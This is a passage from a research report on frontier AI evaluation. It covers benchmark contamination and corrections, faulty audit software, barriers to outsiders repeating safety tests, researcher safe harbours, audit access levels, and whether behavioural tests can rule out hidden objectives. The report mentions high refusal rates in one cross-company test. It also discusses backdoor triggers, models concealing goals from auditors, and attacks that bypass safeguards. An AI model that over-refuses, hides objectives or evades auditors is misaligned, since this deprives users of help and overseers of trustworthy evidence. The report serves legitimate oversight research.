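There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer that holds the answers can gain an advantage without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose it has 20 versions, each of which can solve 25% of problems like these. On 300 problems, chance moves a score by about

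√(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 2.5 percentage points

If the versions are lucky on different problems, the best of the 20 will score nearly 30% on average. The extra points would disappear on a fresh set of problems. A developer without the answers can't select versions this way, so giving one company access also makes comparisons between companies less fair.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Its benchmark page now states that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can take this into account, but it would be a poor arrangement for an official test.

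### Corrections that move the scores

FrontierMath also had errors that expert vetting had missed. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the details of the June correction:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
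|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

About a year and a half after the announcement, Epoch had changed or removed a total of 147 of 350 problems (42%). Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, because outside mathematicians could not check the problems and report mistakes.

On the new version, scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The old version had therefore worked fairly well for readers who wanted to know which model was best at mathematics, but it would have worked much less well for a regulator with a fixed limit. If a rule had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 70%, a faulty answer key could have kept a model below the limit when its real ability was above it. After the correction, the regulator would have had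 to retest every model and decide whether 70% was still the right limit.

Epoch acted responsibly by publishing the counts, keeping the old version available and rerunning models on the new one. The creators of many academic benchmarks have no budget for this.

### When the check is broken

An auditor can test a benchmark by changing its questions. Relabeling the options from A, B and C to 1, 2 and 3 should leave a model's score about the same, while changing a question so that a different option is correct should change the model's answer. If the score shifts when the labels change and the answers stay the same when the questions change, the benchmark is probably measuring something other than the intended property.

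Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tried this on five safety benchmarks and found that their own checking software kept producing plausible but wrong results. They describe five kinds of failure:

- **The change never reached the model.** The software relabelled the options in one file, but the program that scored the model built its questions from another. For two benchmarks, every relabelled question was identical to the original.
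- **The software could not read the answers.** In one case it recognised only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. A change in the model's writing style could then look like a change in its ability.
- **The scoring did not follow the benchmark's rules.** One model scored 99% on CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes. This looked like near-perfect fairness, but the software had marked the more stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct one.
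- **The error bars ignored the pairing.** Each changed question belongs with its original. If the auditor draws random samples of the two separately, the estimate of uncertainty is unreliable.
- **The result had two opposite meanings.** On BBQ, another test of bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the people in the question belong to a different group. An unchanged answer could mean that the model is fair or that the benchmark is insensitive.

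A fix for an earlier bug caused one of the scoring errors. The new code looked up the probabilities of the words "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the model's 50 likeliest next words. Usually neither word was among them, so the software defaulted to the more common label, and rewording the questions appeared to have no effect. Li and colleagues noticed the error only when they inspected the raw values.

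They propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still proposals. They draw no conclusion about whether any of the five benchmarks is valid.

The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. It covers two small open models, 200 questions per benchmark and one team's code. The evidence about error bars comes partly from a third model outside the main study. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every bug they found, with the wrong number it produced and the size of the correction. This would take little work and would let readers tell whether auditors found no problems or never checked for them.

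### The case against one standard test

If a licence or a large contract depended on a benchmark, developers would train their models on tasks that resemble it. The score could then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure, even if nobody cheated.

A fixed test can also become too easy before a committee has agreed on it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026. Once every strong model scores near the top, a benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer distinguish between them.

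A standard test could also lead everyone to neglect whatever it leaves out. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns that automated grading favours properties that are easy for a machine to score. A standard test would face the same pressure, because it is much easier to score whether a model refuses a given list of requests than whether it would help a determined attacker.

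Hidden questions help with the first problem, but they are hard to keep hidden. Most frontier models run on their developers' computers, so the tester has to send the questions to the developer. The developer may promise not to store them, but outsiders can't easily check.

Another solution is to replace the questions regularly. This is expensive when the answers need expert judgement. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test whose organisers collected problems from mathematicians and paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days. New questions also make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. Testers can reuse some old questions to check whether the new edition is harder, but they then have to keep those questions secret for longer.

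The most promising option is to standardise the procedure and the report but let the questions change. Every tester would state what the test measures, how they chose the tasks, which harness they used, how they scored refusals and how uncertain the result is. Readers could then see why two reports disagreed, even if the reports used different questions. Letting the questions change would also give developers more freedom to choose favourable tests, so someone independent would still have to judge their choices.

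### What already exists

Several organisations have built some part of such a standard:

| Effort | What it standardises | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's face-recognition tests | The images, the error measures and the way the test runs | Software vendors, and agencies that buy from them |
| AILuminate | Hazard categories, prompts and grades for chatbots | Developers and business customers |
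| The international network's guide | Steps for choosing and running automated tests | Third-party evaluators, voluntarily |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Companies that want a certificate to show customers |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | How to measure and report the performance of classifiers | Developers and testers of such systems |
| CEN-CENELEC's drafts | Ways to meet the EU's requirements for high-risk AI | Makers of those systems and the bodies that assess them |

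The face-recognition tests come closest to meeting the five requirements. NIST, the US standards agency, has accepted software for continuous testing since 2017. A vendor sends a compiled program, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the vendor never sees, such as visa pictures and police mugshots. NIST publishes how often the program matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. In 2019 it compared 189 algorithms from 99 developers across demographic groups this way. For many of them, the rate of false matches was 10 to 100 times higher in some groups than in others, which an average score would have hidden.

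NIST's face recognition test would be hard to copy for frontier models. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but experts disagree about what counts as dangerous help from a model. Face recognition vendors also give NIST their software to test, and frontier developers rarely hand over theirs. Even in face recognition, a low error rate on NIST's photographs doesn't guarantee that a police force will use the software well.

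AILuminate applies some of the same ideas to chatbots. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released it in December 2024. It has about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and a separate public set for practice. Grader models check whether each answer breaks written rules, and the system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most grades depend on how the system's rate of bad answers compares with a reference system's. MLCommons is less independent than NIST because its members include companies whose models it grades. AILuminate also tests only answers to single requests, which is very different from testing what an AI agent could do with a computer and a week to work.

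The formal standards mostly concern organisations and methods. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lets a company earn certification by showing that it has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks. No model has to reach a particular score. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, is closer to a testing standard, but it covers systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act, and it released a draft on quality management for public comment in October 2025. Its work covers high-risk uses such as hiring, not the general abilities of frontier models.

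The international network published its guide in July 2026. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the guide, the network tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, check whether a benchmark is saturated or contaminated, and compare automated grades with human ones on a sample of answers. Evaluators comparing models should always score the answers the same way, but good elicitation may require different prompts for different models.

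The advice is sensible, and much of it addresses the failures that Bean and colleagues found. But it covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are central to many claims about the safety of frontier AI. For studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, it refers evaluators to preliminary suggestions from RAND, a research organisation.

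## What stops outsiders from repeating a developer's safety tests?

Even a sound benchmark can settle a dispute only if outsiders can run it on the same model, and often they can't. The developer may never have released the version it tested, or may have since withdrawn it. It may keep the test questions secret. Its terms of service may forbid the prompts a safety test needs, and researchers who send them anyway can lose their accounts.

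### The version outsiders get

When OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, nobody outside the company could buy access to the model. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version, which scored about 10%.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. Suppose OpenAI used the 180 problems that were in the set at the time. Epoch used 290 from a later version. Luck would then typically move the difference between the two scores by about

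√(0.25 × 0.75/180 + 0.10 × 0.90/290) = 3.7 percentage points

and the gap was about 15. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used stronger software around the model, let it compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. ARC Prize, which had also tested o3 in December, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI's December results had in fact included a lower figure close to Epoch's, so the re-run did not catch the company in a false statement. It revealed that the headline number described a set-up customers never got. Without the December version, outsiders could not work out which explanation was right.

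Developers share some versions of their models only with testers they have chosen. METR received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio tested an early GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology filters off. Other researchers can read the results, but they can't repeat the tests without access to those versions.

Outsiders also can't repeat a test on a model that is no longer available. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat a study of how well models summarise computer code. OpenAI had withdrawn code-davinci-002, the model used for most of the study, and only one of the three models in a smaller comparison was still available.

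Without a date, a model's name can refer to different software from one month to the next. Developers reduce this problem by selling dated versions that they promise not to change. This helps as long as the version stays on sale and the developer keeps the promise, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how well developers keep such promises.

### Missing questions and limits

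Outsiders cannot repeat some of the tests described earlier, such as FrontierMath and OpenAI's exercise in predicting experimental results, because their questions or answers are secret, which is also what makes them good tests. In early 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that no leading company provided reproducible evaluations of how well its safeguards worked.

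An outsider can write new questions similar to the developer's. If the new test gives the same result, the developer's claim becomes more credible, because it no longer depends on one set of questions. If the result differs, the outsider can't tell whether the developer made a mistake or the new questions were harder.

When a developer does not give a number for a threshold, as Anthropic does not for CB-2, an outsider could repeat all of the company's measurements exactly and still not know whether the model had passed.

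### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT for individuals outside Europe, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover business use. Neither has a clause against safety research or publishing test results, nor do OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. But other clauses restrict what a tester can do.

Business customers of Grok, xAI's model, now sign SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*. These replaced xAI's *Terms of Service*, and the restriction from the older version in this table may have changed:

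| Terms | What customers may not do | Effect on a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Rules out successful attacks on safeguards |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | "Automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | Rules out collecting answers by script |
| Anthropic, business use | "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" | Could cover attempts to work out how a model is built |
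| Anthropic, business use | "build a competing product or service" | Restricts rival developers more than independent testers |
| xAI, business use, earlier version | Help develop anything "similar to or competitive with any Service" | Could affect a university that builds its own chatbot |

The ban on bypassing safeguards matters most, because many safety tests are meant to find out whether someone can bypass them. Researchers can't avoid the ban by switching from ChatGPT to the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, because the 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for API customers has the same ban. Under that agreement, neither side normally has to pay for the other's indirect losses, such as lost profits, but this limit doesn't protect a customer who breaches restrictions such as this one.

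Running an ordinary benchmark through the API breaks none of these rules. It is less clear whether they allow tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use". A researcher who asks about a pathogen to see whether the model refuses is not developing a weapon, but the prompt may look exactly like one from somebody who is.

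Publishing test results is easier than running the tests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic give business customers ownership of the model's answers, and Anthropic treats those answers as the customer's confidential information, so publishing them doesn't disclose Anthropic's secrets. However, OpenAI's API agreement bars customers from putting OpenAI's name on their websites or in their media without written permission. Read literally, this could cover a table of test results, although the clause is clearly aimed at marketing.

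### The comparison with databases

In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a benchmark in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent, and other database vendors adopted similar terms. People in the industry still call these terms "DeWitt clauses".

Google has used a less strict version. *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes the condition for Cloud Spanner, a Google database. Customers may run benchmarks, but they need Google's written consent to publish the results and must give Google the information it needs to replicate the test. Google may have changed the wording since, and the post concerns a database, not its Gemini models. Requiring testers to share their methods is a good idea, but this condition gives only Google the right to see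 them.

A DeWitt clause lets customers test a product but forbids them to publish the results. The OpenAI and Anthropic terms, by contrast, let customers publish, so scores for mathematics and programming are easy to find. But OpenAI's terms forbid the attacks that would show whether its safeguards work. As a result, readers can find much more independent evidence about a model's capabilities than about its safety.

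Access before release is closer to the DeWitt arrangement. Under xAI's earlier terms, anything a customer received in a non-public trial was confidential.

### Suspended accounts and possible lawsuits

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They give few details, to protect the researchers. In the case they do describe, an artist was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or explanation. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

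This evidence shows that suspensions happen but not how often. Much of the paper's account of the field comes from informal conversations among researchers who had chosen to do this work, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start. Longpre and colleagues also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Still, a researcher who loses an account can't use it for any other project either. Because of this risk, some researchers study milder attacks than the ones that concern them most, which could make published results too reassuring.

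The current terms leave developers a lot of discretion. OpenAI can suspend a ChatGPT user whose activity "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else", though the user can appeal. Anthropic can suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its rules. Anthropic can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, which is a serious risk for a six-month study.

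Researchers in the United States could also be sued under two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that protect copyrighted work. Courts have not settled how either law applies to someone who uses prompts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules.

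In the nearest case that Longpre and colleagues cite, OpenAI responded to a copyright suit from the New York Times by arguing that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Researchers also petitioned for a copyright exemption to cover studies of bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress declined the request in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which saw the companies' control over their platforms as the main obstacle to such studies.

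Fear of lawsuits may well prevent more outside testing than lawsuits themselves do. A university lawyer who can't rule out a legal claim can easily avoid the risk by advising against the project.

### Confidentiality and cost

Testers with the best access are often the least free to help others repeat their work. A tester under a non-disclosure agreement, as METR was for GPT-5.6 Sol, may be unable to share the transcripts, the settings or the model's chain of thought, which another team would need to reproduce its published conclusions.

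Cost is a smaller obstacle than one might expect, at least for simple tests. Angermeir and colleagues spent about $590 on model use across the five studies they managed to run. They capped spending at $500 a study, so they repeated only part of the most expensive one, at about $30 per repetition.

Tests with human participants are far more expensive. To be large enough to settle the claim, the five-day trial of novices in the worked example would need about 3,350 days of participants' time. Whoever ran it would also have to pay for a laboratory and for experts to score the results. Few universities could afford to repeat such a trial just to check a company's result.

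### How often a replication succeeds

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published research on language models. They collected 85 articles about the models from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 appeared to come with complete code and data. The researchers could run only five of the 18.

The team repeated each experiment up to 30 times and worked out the range within which 95% of results should fall. It then checked whether the published figures were inside that range. None of the five studies reproduced completely:

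| What the models had to do | One published figure | 95% range on repetition | Figures that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate code from Python | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | 0 of 2 |
| Summarise Java code | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 | None |
| Write text-search patterns | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | 5 of 26 |
| Find security flaws | 51.8% | 50.3–53.8% | About two-thirds |
| Sort computer logs | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | 25 of 32 |

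With a 95% range, one or two of the 26 figures for text-search patterns might fall outside their ranges by chance, but 21 did. The study of security flaws did better partly because some of its ranges were very wide. One measure of precision varied from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same test, so a wide spread of published figures would have counted as replicated.

Most of the problems were mundane. Of the 18 articles, six had missing files, six had trouble with the versions of software they relied on, five had faulty code and five used retired models. Some articles had several of these problems. Many of the 18 had a badge certifying that reviewers had found their materials reusable, but a year later about half of those no longer met the badge's requirements.

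A failed replication doesn't prove that the original study was wrong. The code for ten of the 18 articles didn't specify the exact model version, so the team had to choose one and may have tested a different model from the one in the article. The team also chose not to ask the original researchers for help, to keep the replications independent. The replication study covers only software engineering and OpenAI's models, so its success rate may not apply to safety tests. But retired models and missing files would stop a safety replication just as easily, and when a developer withholds the test questions from a system card, outsiders have less to work with than this team did.

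Outsiders need more than the code to repeat a test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Of these, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run.

Safety research itself has very few replications to count. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave in ways compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. The sample is so small that the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%, and only one person classified the papers. A bigger problem is that a paper can't cite a replication published after it, so this method probably misses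 most replications.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In an unusual exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August 2025. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards to make this possible. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude overall. In a test of whether models make up facts, OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Either company could have made its own models look better by reporting only the measure that favored them.

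The exchange gave each company a useful second opinion, but neither repeated the tests behind the other's published claims. Each used tests it had developed alongside its own models, which may have given those models an advantage. The companies also compete for customers, so each had an interest in finding faults in the other's models.

The exchange also depended on goodwill. WIRED reported that same month that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its ban on building competing products. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception was sensible, but independent researchers can't count on getting one.

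### Which secrets are worth keeping

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone make it. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without safeguards. Details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors. Once test questions are public, future models may learn the answers.

These reasons justify only part of what developers withhold or forbid:

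| Obstacle | What developers can justify | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Keeping weights and unsafeguarded versions away from the public | Being the only ones who choose the testers |
| Retired models | Ending normal service when it costs too much | Leaving testers with no way to use an old version |
| Secret tests | Hiding dangerous questions, and answers that models could learn | Hiding scoring rules, sample sizes and thresholds |
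| Bans on attacking safeguards | Stopping people who want harmful answers | Punishing researchers who report what they find |
| Confidentiality agreements | Protecting weights and training methods | Controlling what a tester concludes |

Thresholds are the clearest example of test details that developers could publish safely. An attacker gains nothing useful from knowing that "80% on this test counts as High". Publishing the limit also wouldn't make it easier to train a model to score just below it, because the developer trains the model and already knows the limit.

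Whether developers should keep retired models available is harder to judge, because running them takes expensive hardware that could serve paying customers. A reasonable compromise would be to store the weights and bring a model back for a few weeks when a tester has a good reason to use it. The developer would not have to disclose anything new, since the public has already used the model.

Trade secrets are the hardest obstacle to overcome, because outsiders can't tell whether a withheld detail is commercially valuable or merely embarrassing until someone independent has examined it. Technical methods may eventually help, for instance by running a secret test on a secret model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor.

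### Safe harbours for researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises to people who research their models in good faith. A **legal safe harbour** is a promise not to sue them. The developer agrees to treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim under copyright law, and waive any of its terms that would forbid the research. A **technical safe harbour** is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. It includes independent review of research proposals, a transparent appeals process and the return of any account suspended by mistake.

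In return, researchers must limit their attacks to the systems that the company has put in scope. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually up to 90 days. They must not disrupt the service, harm users or go looking for other people's data.

Both promises would cover traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and every other kind of bad behaviour that the company's usage policy prohibits. In 2024, most existing safe harbours covered only security flaws. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues object to this most, because a company that dislikes a finding could then withdraw its protection.

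One objection to protecting safety researchers from lawsuits and account bans is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The answer is fairly convincing for lawsuits, because a company can look at what the person did, and someone who kept a flaw secret and exploited it would get no protection. It is weaker for account bans, because the company has to decide whether to block a user before it knows what the user will do. If someone is extracting instructions for a weapon, finding out three months later that they never filed a report is too late to stop them.

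One solution is to have universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. This suits the most dangerous tests, but it could again limit access to a small group if developers approve only a few partners. For milder tests, such as whether a chatbot produces insults, a good appeals process may be enough.

A company's safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors, and in some places it is illegal to generate certain images for any reason. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to provide their own guidance and, where necessary, legal protection. Even with permission to test, researchers who need a retired model or an undisclosed threshold would have to rely on the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

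In 2025, Longpre and a larger group followed up with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes with safe harbours at each developer, and a shared system for sending reports to every company that might be affected. Sharing matters because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others, but a detailed report could help attackers if it leaked before everyone had fixed the flaw. Developers would also need staff to sort serious reports from trivial ones.

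OpenAI has come closest to adopting the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. As of late 2026, neither OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT nor Anthropic's terms for business customers include an exception for safety research, so researchers who want to attack a safeguard must find a separate policy that allows it or ask first.

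## How deep must an audit go, and can it go deep without exposing secrets?

How much of a model an auditor may see is a separate question from whether the auditor may test it. An auditor who sees more can check more claims, but a thief could also reach anything the developer opens to the auditor. Anyone who wants deeper audits therefore has to explain what the extra access is for and how to protect it.

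### What each kind of access can establish

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors should see a model's internals and the documents about its development, rather than rely on its interface alone. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise the main reasons in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. A tester can try only a limited number of prompts, and the choice of prompts reflects the tester's own assumptions. Without knowing how the developer built the model, the tester may also misjudge what caused an answer.

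The limit on prompts matters most when a failure is rare. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and the trigger turns up in one of every million ordinary prompts. The chance that a tester hits it with 100,000 prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

A model's gradients measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. An auditor who can see them can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists this search among the tests that need at least gray-box access.

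Each kind of access supports different conclusions:

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That the product fails on some prompts, and how often | What the model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards |
| Interface with safeguards off | The model's underlying abilities, and how much the safeguards add | Abilities that weak elicitation misses or the model conceals |
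| Reasoning traces | Whether a low score came from refusal or inability | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Weights and activations (the values a model computes as it works) | Backdoors, and internal signs of deception | Whether an internal signal means what the auditor thinks |
| Training data and records | Whether test questions were in the training data, and whether the developer reported all its tests | Anything the developer altered or left out |
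| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written rules | What staff don't know or won't say |

An auditor can examine a model's internals without having a copy of its weights. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on a model but cannot take its weights away.

Access to records has a different weakness, because the company could have edited them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence about AI agents from 0 to 3 by who could have tampered with it. An agent's own account of what it did gets a 0. Logs get a 1 if the agent can't change them but its provider can, a 2 if nobody can change them unnoticed once they are stored, and a 3 if the provider also couldn't have faked them before they were stored. An auditor with complete access to a company's ordinary logs still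 has only grade 1 evidence.

Auditors who receive millions of log entries will probably use AI to read them, which creates another problem. If the auditor's AI comes from the same model family as the system under audit, both may overlook the same faults. Suppose each misses 20% of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss a given fault is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

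The chance that both miss is 4% if their misses are unrelated and 12% if the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5. If ρ is 1, the chance is 20%, and the auditor's AI adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

### Access levels and the EU's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from 2025, commits the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means in practice. It does say that this can be best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, match each phrase to an access level:

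| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Gray-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

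The match is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change. On this reading, a developer could meet the Code's lowest standard with the kind of access that Casper and colleagues had called insufficient. Casper co-wrote both papers, and they are consistent because the levels describe access without implying that AL1 is enough for a rigorous audit.

How much an audit can find also depends on time. An auditor with two months and only the model's interface may well learn more than one with the weights and four days, because evaluators need time to design tests for a particular model, fix their own mistakes and run the tests again. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues consider take more than 20 business days.

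### How much a reader must take on trust

Access levels describe what the auditor gets. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far a reader can rely on the conclusion:

| Level | What the auditor examines | What readers take on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, usually for a few weeks, through the interface, with some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Early pilots done |
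| AAL-2 | One or more systems and the company's practices, for months, with gray-box access, logs and interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Any system, process or decision, for years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
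| AAL-4 | Everything in AAL-3 plus the hardware, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could also say that it reproduced the results of the company's own tests and that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the parties expect each other to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

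The assumption about samples at AAL-2 matters more than it may seem. Suppose a company has 1,000 test logs and has doctored five of them. If the auditor reads 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the five is

1 − C(995, 100) / C(1000, 100) = 41%

An auditor who checks a sample of logs would almost certainly find a doctored one if 50 had been doctored, but would probably miss them all if only a few had been. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch widespread sloppiness but not a few well-chosen lies. Brundage and colleagues separate the lower levels from the higher ones in roughly this way.

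An auditor can also be right about everything in the sample and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the company's best-behaved model, while a riskier one is in use elsewhere, perhaps only inside the company.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction to the model after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent with many tools.
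- The public interface is well protected, but the weights sit in storage that isn't.

For this reason they want auditors to assess whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions.

They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Some co-authors work at organisations that assess frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also stand to benefit from more of it.

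Their survey of practice as of December 2025 explains why they set the minimum so low:

| Dimension | What they found |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent, often without details of method |
| Access | Mostly black-box, with a small number of deeper collaborations with government institutes |
| Rigour | Very uneven, and few published accounts of the threats that the tests were meant to cover |
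| Standardisation | At an early stage, with most evaluations under confidential one-off contracts |
| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots |
| Scope | Mostly models, seldom safeguards or a company's safety culture |
| Scale and independence | Voluntary, limited to a few developers and dependent on their goodwill |

They considered AAL-1 the highest level of auditing then practiced, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach it. The table's row on access is now partly out of date, because METR and others began working inside some developers in autumn 2026.

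### Can tests of behaviour prove that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that most current audits use the wrong kind of evidence. Some of the most important safety claims are that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. They say behavioural tests can't settle such claims because a model that hides an objective leaves the same record as one that never had it, which is much the same problem that worried METR.

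Seth and Sankarapu ask two questions about any AI law or guideline: whether a company's documents satisfy the text (legal sufficiency), and whether an independent party could check the underlying claim with the access such parties can usually get (verification feasibility). A company can fully comply with a law even if no outsider can verify its claims. They call the difference between the access verification would need and the access available the "audit gap", and they found one in all 21 laws, guidelines and similar texts they examined. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, came closest to having no gap because it mostly covers properties that testers can measure from outside, such as bias and robustness.

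The argument about evidence is sound for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but weaker for one that makes mistakes. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would give itself away in one test out of ten, it would pass 50 independent tests only 0.5% of the time. After 50 clean tests, the probability of a hidden objective falls to

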